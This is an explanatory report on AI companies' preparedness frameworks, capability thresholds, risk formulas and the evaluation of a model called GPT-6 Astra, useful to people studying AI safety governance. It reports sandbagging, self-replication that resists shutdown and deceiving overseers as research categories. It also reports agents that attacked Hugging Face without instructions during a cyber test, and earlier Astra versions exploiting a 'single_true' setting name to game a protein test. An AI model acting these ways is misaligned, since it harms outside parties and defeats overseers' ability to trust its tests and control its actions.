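# Preparedness frameworks and risk scoring in frontier AI release decisions

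## What a preparedness framework is and where the practice came from

A preparedness framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will recognise that one of its models has become dangerous, and what it will do before releasing that model or developing it further. Such documents are generally called safety frameworks. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). They cover only severe harm from frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. Biased answers, invented facts and everyday misuse fall under other company policies.

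Companies began publishing preparedness frameworks in 2023. Most of the practice is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of it into law.

### The if-then idea

A safety framework centres on a conditional promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

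The "if" in that example is a model that could act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to build a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the line if its coaching would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than one in ten. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

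Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise. METR, a research group that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, made this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Someone who wants a moratorium on AI development should expect the promise to take effect soon, while someone who thinks the worry is premature should expect it to require little beyond the testing. METR noted that the argument holds only if the tests are accurate enough, and its staff worried both about tests that miss a danger and about tests that constantly raise false alarms.

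Karnofsky doubted that anyone could fully rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails a test might pass it with better prompts or tools. Companies usually leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof. Karnofsky also thought the method was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because there is no single moment to prepare for.

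Carrying out the promise takes five steps:

1. The company chooses the areas of risk it will track, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. For each area it defines one or more capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.
3. It tests the model to find out whether the model has reached a threshold or is close to one.
4. It judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for a model with that ability.
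5. Someone with the authority to do so decides whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop work on it.

Since 2025, OpenAI's procedure has followed this order closely. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on the design and effectiveness of the safeguards. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both and advises the company's leadership on whether release is safe enough. The order matters because a company whose tests miss an ability may never assess the safeguards.

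### Capability, risk and residual risk

A chainsaw can cut through a tree trunk or a leg. This capability is the same whether a forester or a child is holding the saw. The risk is how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, so it depends on who uses the saw, how often and where. A chain brake, protective trousers and a locked shed all lower the risk without changing how well the saw cuts. Some risk remains because brakes sometimes fail and people forget to lock sheds, and this is called the residual risk.

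Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the same distinction into a formula for the misuse of AI:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts at a given kind of attack in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm a successful attempt causes. To find what AI adds, they subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it, then sum the differences over all kinds of attack.

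An example with invented numbers shows how these parts fit together. Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, and each success causes $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new model helps with every attempt and raises the success rate to 3 in 100, the expected harm rises to $30 million, of which the model adds $20 million. Now suppose safeguards block that help in 900 of the 1,000 attempts. Those 900 attempts produce 9 successes at the old rate, and the other 100 produce 3 at the higher rate, for a total of $12 million in expected harm. The residual risk from the model is then $2 million a year, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

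To account for how a company releases a model, Anterola and colleagues also multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can use through the company's own service. Restricting access to approved customers lowers the factor below 1. Publishing the weights can raise it above 1, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections.

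Real values for these quantities are hard to find. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of their other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. This is a large part of why most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, since a company can test what a model does in a laboratory far more easily than it can count real attackers. However, these tests do not directly measure the harm that companies fear. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in a November update that in many cases the frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible effects in the world.

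A company can announce that a model has crossed a threshold and still argue that releasing it is safe. OpenAI's first framework made this harder to see because it used a single scale, from low to critical, for both "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" risk, yet defined the levels mostly by what a model could do. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines thresholds by capability and has the company separately assess how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place.

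### From one company's policy to a common practice

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks on 19 September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed the language models of the day at level 2, where a model might show early signs of a dangerous ability but would be too unreliable, or too little better than a search engine, to be much use. Level 3 meant a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomous ability. The company left level 4 undefined and promised to write safeguards for it before any model reached level 3.

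Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. A week later, ARC Evals published its own general account, in which it called for any such policy to include five elements: limits on dangerous capabilities, protections needed to contain them, tests that give early warning, a readiness to pause, and ways for others to check that the company keeps its commitments. The British government was promoting the same idea that autumn under the name "responsible capability scaling", as Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

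OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework covering four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop a model further only if it scored high or below. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative".

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described three components: identifying the capabilities that could lead to severe harm, testing models often enough to get warning before they reach those levels, and applying a plan of safeguards when the warning comes. They called the framework exploratory and thought that the models of the time could not yet pose these risks. The framework tied safeguards to thresholds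 more loosely than the other two documents did. Karnofsky pointed out in his Carnegie Endowment paper that Google DeepMind had not said which safeguards went with which threshold, and would decide case by case.

Four days later, the practice spread beyond these three companies. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the commitments in the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. A company would go ahead with a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model at all. Companies could define their thresholds by capability, estimated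 risk or other factors.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. According to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025. Six had not, among them the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had each published a document of a different kind.

### Why the companies wrote the rules themselves

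The companies say they need these frameworks partly because dangerous abilities are hard to predict. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive said that particular skills arrive unpredictably even though overall progress in AI is predictable. Amodei compared this to a car industry in which each new model might unexpectedly gain a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost. Carmakers would then need to test constantly and decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. No regulator had such a procedure ready, but the developers had access to the models and could write rules, try them and change them quickly.

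They also wanted the documents to change behaviour, beginning with their own. Anthropic (2026) later called its policy "an internal forcing function", because staff have a reason to finish a safeguard if a launch depends on it. Amodei had told the summit that Anthropic's security and misuse teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. The company also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy the policy and compete on safety, and it expected that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act.

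Anthropic reports mixed results from its policy. The policy pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. But the hoped-for agreement about risk mostly did not emerge. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, though its admission of failure is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest.

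The early proponents of voluntary rules did not present them as enough. Amodei called them a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. METR expected them to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it edited its page to say so more clearly after readers worried that it was offering them in place of laws. Karnofsky wrote that people should not expect such promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. METR and Karnofsky also described an escape clause that would let a company exceed its own limits if a less careful rival were pressing ahead. METR wanted any company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

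### What twelve policies have in common

METR has compared the companies' published policies since August 2024. The latest edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, appears to be from December 2025 and covers twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
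|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a released model | 12 |
| Accountability, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Effort to bring out a model's full capability in tests | 7 |

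All twelve companies promise safeguards in their policies, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds to trigger them. Four of the policies also contain no conditions for halting development, which is a more demanding commitment. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine elements.

The counts show whether a policy includes an element, but little about how strict that element is. For example, METR counts "intentions" to set up oversight as accountability, and it cautions that some of the policies differ substantially. The counts also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, issued that April. The policies have converged more on areas of risk than on commitments. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common areas among the twelve.

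## How risk categories and thresholds are defined

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, puts a risk on its main list only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI credited Meta's framework as a partial source for these criteria.

1. Plausible: someone can trace a path from an ability of frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
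3. Severe: the harm at the end of the path is large enough to pass the company's bar.
4. Net new: nobody could already cause the harm in this way with the tools of about 2021. Scale, cost and the kind of attacker all count, so an old crime qualifies if AI puts it within reach of far more people.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage arrives at once, or nobody has a workable way to put it right.

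OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition doesn't specify how likely such a harm must be before it becomes unacceptable. It is also not a legal definition. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and warns there that this document may define catastrophic risk differently.

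The 2021 baseline matters because each model improves only somewhat on the last. If OpenAI compared each new model with its predecessor, it might never see a large increase, even if the models had improved a lot since 2021.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company still applied the 2025 thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

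### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls them tracked categories and sets two capability thresholds in each. High applies to capabilities that significantly expand existing routes to severe harm, and Critical applies to those that could create unprecedented ones. A model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

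In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice" meaningful help towards making a known weapon, beyond what that person could do with unlimited use of 2021 tools. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it either enables an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the pathogens that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention places in its top class, or operates laboratory equipment and makes a biological threat from start to finish on its own.

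Even the High threshold doesn't specify how many novices a model must be able to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, asks whether the help must work for one novice in 10,000 or for all of them. The wording covers both cases, although a model that can coach only a rare, gifted beginner to success is very different from one that works for anybody.

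A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The same commentary objects to the emphasis on automation because a model could make human hackers far more effective long before it replaced them.

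Self-improvement means speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI sets the High threshold at the point where a model helps as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold has two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that jumps as large as the one between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models take about four weeks each, a fifth of the time needed in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

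The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that, at four weeks a generation, OpenAI would be at least three generations further on by the time it had confirmed the late sign, the pace of progress. The number would probably be higher, because each new model would help to build the next. Mowshowitz concluded that only the early sign could give a useful warning. OpenAI seems to agree at least that the pace of progress is a late sign, since it labels it a "lagging indicator".

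### What OpenAI leaves off the list

Some abilities worry OpenAI but do not meet the five criteria. It calls these research categories, and it promises to study them and work out how to measure them, without promising to test every release for them. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, which means carrying out something like a full cyberattack with no human direction
- sandbagging, or performing worse on a safety test than in real use
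- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI gives different reasons for not fully tracking certain risks. It considers the possible harms from autonomy and self-replication too poorly understood. It cannot study nuclear risk properly outside a classified setting because much of the expertise needed to build a weapon is classified, and an attacker would also need fissile material. Sandbagging does no direct damage, but it could make the tests for other risks unreliable.

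A research category can still affect a release. If a model has reached High in a tracked category and can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI lists as a "potential" response requiring a report on how OpenAI would contain a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can tell when, or whether, OpenAI will measure these abilities.

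Persuasion was a tracked risk in the 2023 framework but is now in neither group. OpenAI said it made the change because many of the problems need society-wide solutions and the risk does not fit its definition of severe harm. The company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

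Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories mainly because of the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Propaganda spreads slowly, and people can in principle answer it. Mowshowitz replied that a sufficiently persuasive model might prevent correction, because the people who would have to stop it would no longer want to. OpenAI's old Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, and Mowshowitz argued that society would respond too late to stop such a model.

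This was part of Mowshowitz's wider complaint about the list. A danger can be added only if it has a name, a known path to harm and a test. Mowshowitz thinks a company that prepares only for attacks it can describe in detail will fail, especially against AI systems that can find paths their developers did not foresee. The 2025 framework dropped the 2023 version's category for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI can now add a danger after identifying it, which Mowshowitz thinks defeats the purpose of preparing.

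*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the opposite view on both deletions. It calls the loss of "unknown unknowns" good, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it anyway. A practical argument for this is that if a company promises to stop when a test result passes a threshold, outsiders can ask whether it did. No result could show that an unnamed danger had arrived, so nobody could say that the company had broken its promise.

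That argument is a good reason not to set a threshold for unknown dangers, but a much weaker reason not to require companies to look for them. A company can set aside people and time for open-ended testing without knowing what they will find. The measurability defence also does little to explain the treatment of persuasion, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it labels exploratory. Google agrees with OpenAI that this kind of harm moves slowly and that society has defences, but it kept the risk on its list and concluded that such models need less costly security.

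An incident in 2026 partly supports each side. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used a skill from a tracked category, and the cybersecurity threshold already called for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. But attacking an outside company without instructions looks more like long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had left as a subject for research. The damage was also far below the level defined as severe harm, so the incident cannot show how well the list of tracked categories would work in a catastrophe.

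### The thresholds of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar concerns but set different thresholds. The table paraphrases those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, issued in July, and in Google's framework, version 3.1, issued in April. Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which mark a risk of severe harm. In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in two areas to identify risks of significant harm at a lower level of capability.

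| Risk | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in getting and using a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CCL: help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. TCL: similar help, but with a risk of significant harm only. Both also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
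| New chemical or biological weapons | The model can stand in for one of the few hundred top specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | CCL: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Manipulation | None | CCL, exploratory: the model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with severe harm a reasonable expectation |
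| Misaligned AI | People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access and some capacity for subterfuge, so that sabotage leading towards a catastrophe is plausible | TCL: the model knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough, that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Automated AI research | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause | CCL for acceleration: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. CCL for automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

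The most visible difference is in cybersecurity. A model with Astra's hacking skills crosses OpenAI's highest threshold, but those skills alone would not cross any threshold in Anthropic's table. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new biological weapons, which it revised in May 2026. Its scenario involves a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

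Some entries depend on more than a model's capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on use, so a company could cross it by giving the same model more responsibility. Google's threshold for acceleration depends on how much research has already sped up. Such a threshold is easier to support with evidence than a forecast, but it comes late, a weakness Mowshowitz also found in OpenAI's sign of self-improvement.

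Anthropic has explained in the most detail what a change in the speed of AI progress would mean. Suppose AI developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so Anthropic would count progress as doubled if that gain came in a single year. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, since twice the effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

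OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 speed, so on pace alone, Anthropic's threshold should be reached first. But the two companies measure progress somewhat differently. OpenAI measures the time between model generations, while Anthropic compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

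Their baselines for weapons differ too. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google compares with a world that has no generative AI. A model that just crosses one company's threshold could therefore stay below another's, even if all three agreed on what it can do.

Google's two levels for weapons differ mainly in whether the harm is significant or severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds no practical explanation of that difference. The commentary welcomes the lower thresholds because they prompt an assessment before the risk becomes severe. But it calls the definition for stealthy models "notably vague" and says this definition is arguably the most important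 one to get right.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Crossing one now requires a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic recommends the most demanding version of this requirement for the whole industry, but says it cannot promise to follow it alone.

### Reading one threshold word by word

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, based on the framework's cybersecurity threshold. A model qualifies if it can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw. A model also qualifies if it can invent new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from beginning to end, given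 only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the rating in terms of zero-days, and the main evidence also concerns zero-days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes trials in which the company's experts had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI does not say what number counts as "many". Its own expert-led trials covered two products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, also reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in a common database system, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. Counting only full takeovers might give three, which few people would call many. But one could argue that a model able to break browsers, databases and operating systems, which have little in common, can probably break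 a good deal more.

The threshold does not specify how "hardened" a target must be. Engineers harden software by adding protections and closing off ways in, and they can always do more. Astra first succeeded in attacking a browser version that the experts later found lacked some of the public product's protections. The model then adapted the attack and broke the official release too. Yet Irregular reported no success against "fully hardened targets", and Irregular's own browser test switched off the sandbox that normally confines a web page's code. The two accounts are compatible if a normal browser release is hardened but not fully hardened.

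The term "critical systems" raises a related doubt. OpenAI's description of the danger mentions military and industrial systems, but OpenAI tested a browser and an operating system. Although military and industrial sites may well use such software, breaking into one program does not amount to breaking into a whole facility such as a power station.

The phrase "without human intervention" can also be read strictly or loosely. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but the trial's rules barred them from offering ideas or steering the research. When the first browser attack hit a weaker version, people noticed and asked for another attempt on the official release. On a strict reading, this was an important intervention, because without it the model would have stopped short of the hardened target, though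 on a looser reading they only restated the goal. OpenAI uses the looser reading in *Path to Astra*, where it paraphrases the condition as no person "guiding each step".

A careful reader could rate Astra either High or Critical without misreading the threshold. The rating could be High because the model fully succeeded only a few times, it failed against the hardest targets, and people corrected its course at least once. It could be Critical because the model did the difficult part alone, on software that skilled engineers had spent years protecting.

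OpenAI took the more cautious reading. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it tightened security before it had a firm answer. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's handling of doubt affected the outcome as much as the threshold's wording did, since a company in a greater hurry could have used the same wording to defend a rating of High.

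### Stating a tolerable risk in numbers

Other dangerous industries often set a limit on the risk itself. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies could do the same. Under its example rule, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

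One simple version puts a limit on expected harm, the quantity that Anterola and colleagues calculate for misuse. A company multiplies the probability of each scenario it fears by its severity and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p is how much the model raises the probability of a scenario over a year, and s is the damage if the scenario occurs. The numbers in the following example are invented.

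| Scenario | Extra probability in a year | Damage | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fraud campaign | 20% | $500 million | $100 million |
| Attack on a power grid | 0.5% | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.01% | $2 trillion | $200 million |
| Total | | | $800 million |

If the limit is $1 billion a year, the company may release the model. But if it has misjudged the power grid and the extra probability is 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, that entry doubles to $1 billion, and the total rises to $1.3 billion, which is over the limit. The decision depends on a difference of half a percentage point in the estimated probability of an event that may never have happened, and no laboratory test could determine which estimate is right.

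The single total is also about the same for a near-certain loss of $100 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion, although most people would fear the second far more. Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds in other industries more commonly use several pairs of likelihood and severity, which lets a regulator be stricter about the largest disasters.

A numerical risk limit requires a company to decide how much risk it will tolerate before it has a finished model and a launch date, which makes it harder to rationalize a convenient answer. It can also show whether the company is spending its safety budget where the risk is greatest. Engineers remain free to choose the cheapest safeguard that works, whereas a capability threshold may tie them to a measure chosen years earlier.

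Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still found too little evidence to quantify the risk from biological weapons. A strict risk limit could make matters worse by rewarding whoever produces the lowest estimate. It would also require someone to decide how far benefits may offset deaths, how much safety should cost, and what to do when the figures are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more right than companies to make those choices.

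They therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first sets a tolerable level of risk. Analysts then map how a model could cause harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it. Because the risk estimates are not the only basis for the threshold, a bad estimate does less damage than it would if release decisions depended on it directly.

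Companies still rely on capability thresholds because ability is much easier to test than risk. But the published thresholds lack the earlier step of quantifying the risk. Google writes of "expected harm at severe scale" and OpenAI of a "meaningful" increase in risk. Both are claims about probability, but neither company gives a figure. Without one, outsiders have little means of judging whether a threshold is set at the right level, even if they can ask whether a model has crossed it.

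## How test results are turned into a risk level

OpenAI's capability thresholds describe abilities in words, so the company has to decide which test results count as evidence that a model has those abilities. Its framework uses two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated tests run on every covered model before release. Each has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Deep dives take more time and money, and include probing by human experts, studies in real laboratories and assessments by outside organisations.

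Staff put the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. It does not have to follow the scores. The framework calls for "holistic judgment", which includes considering how reliable each test is, and sets no minimum number of tests that a model must pass.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity, and below High in AI self-improvement. The system card, published on 3 September 2026, contains most of the evidence for these ratings.

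### Refusals and the High rating in biology

The High threshold in biology and chemistry is about helping novices. OpenAI suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind learned at the bench and rarely written down, is one of the main things holding novices back. Its four automated tests therefore consist mostly of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The indicative thresholds come from experts' answers to the same questions.

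| Test | Source of the threshold | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
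| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The raw score treats a refusal as a wrong answer. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions that matter to both weapon makers and medical researchers, so a low raw score may mean that the model refused questions it could have answered. For the refusal-adjusted score, OpenAI identifies the refusals and counts each one as correct.

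Astra reaches the threshold on two of the four tests using raw scores and on three using adjusted scores. OpenAI reports three. Astra's ProtocolQA score is below the threshold either way.

The tacit knowledge test is the one that falls below the threshold on the raw score and above it on the adjusted score. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly. The adjusted score is 54 because it also counts as correct the 16 questions that Astra refused or deliberately answered only in part. To reach the threshold of 48, Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right. That seems likely, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered in full, or about 86 percent. The main reason for doubt is that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse the most sensitive questions, which may also be the hardest.

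A refusal-adjusted score counts refusals as correct answers, so a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. This makes it a poor estimate of ability, but it is more useful as an upper limit. On ProtocolQA, the model falls short even with the adjustment, so refusals can't explain its failure to pass. On the tacit knowledge test, the adjusted score is high enough that the model might be able to pass, and OpenAI chose to count this as a pass.

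OpenAI's framework says that testers should use a version of the model with a negligible rate of refusals, even if they have to prepare a separate one. OpenAI had such a "helpful-only" version of Astra and used it for the Critical biology tests, but reported adjusted scores for the High tests. It could have run the helpful-only version on the 60 questions and measured the result more directly, instead of relying on an assumption.

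Refusals also make it hard to compare models. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable model released later in September, scored 79.2 percent on the tacit knowledge test, well above Astra's raw score. Sol and the still smaller GPT-6 Luna each passed two of the four tests on their published scores. OpenAI rated both High, so a High rating evidently does not require passing a majority of the tests.

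Even a clear pass would not directly show that a model meets the threshold, which is about what a novice could achieve with the model's help. The tests involve no novices and instead compare the model's answers with those of experts. OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies, in which people attempt real procedures with and without a model, could change it. It is also considering retiring two of the tests that Astra passed, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may be getting too close to the maximum useful score. That would leave one test that Astra passed and one that it failed.

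### Pass marks for Critical biology

The Critical threshold covers helping an expert create a new kind of biological threat. OpenAI tests part of this by having the model predict the results of real, mostly unpublished experiments on harmless or low-risk subjects. OpenAI believes that designing a dangerous organism would take similar skills. The table gives Astra's best score on each test, from either the standard or the helpful-only version.

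| Prediction test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations affect a human protein (share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which viruses enter which cells (composite score) | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve (error, lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | 11.35 |

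Astra crossed none of the four thresholds. Its predecessor, OpenAI's July flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than Astra on viral evolution and about equally well on packaging. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical.

These pass marks have a weaker basis than those for High. OpenAI set three of them using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for viral evolution it also had a baseline calculated from past mutations. It set the fourth, for packaging, using advice from experts inside and outside the company. OpenAI calls all four preliminary and says the three newer ones were difficult to set.

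A company can measure how well virologists do on a virology quiz, but nobody has measured how accurately a model must predict protein function before it could help an expert build a new pathogen. The experts had to judge that, and OpenAI does not report how much they disagreed. Both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded a packaging threshold of 0.50.

OpenAI argues that the protein test is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly on it probably lacks the broader skill. That is plausible for design, but a model could also help an expert by suggesting ideas or solving practical problems without being good at numerical prediction. None of the four tests covers the other route to Critical, which is making a threat from start to finish without human help. OpenAI says it is working to cover more paths to harm.

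Three of the four tests were new. They replaced two that OpenAI had used on an interim basis, with thresholds informed by a survey of 20 experts. One of the old tests asked the model to pick out working proteins from groups of five. The model was not supposed to know that only one in each group worked, but the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true". Some earlier versions of Astra noticed this and worked out what it meant. The other old test, on designing DNA sequences, used a second AI system's predictions to mark the answers, so a model could have gained marks by reproducing that system's mistakes.

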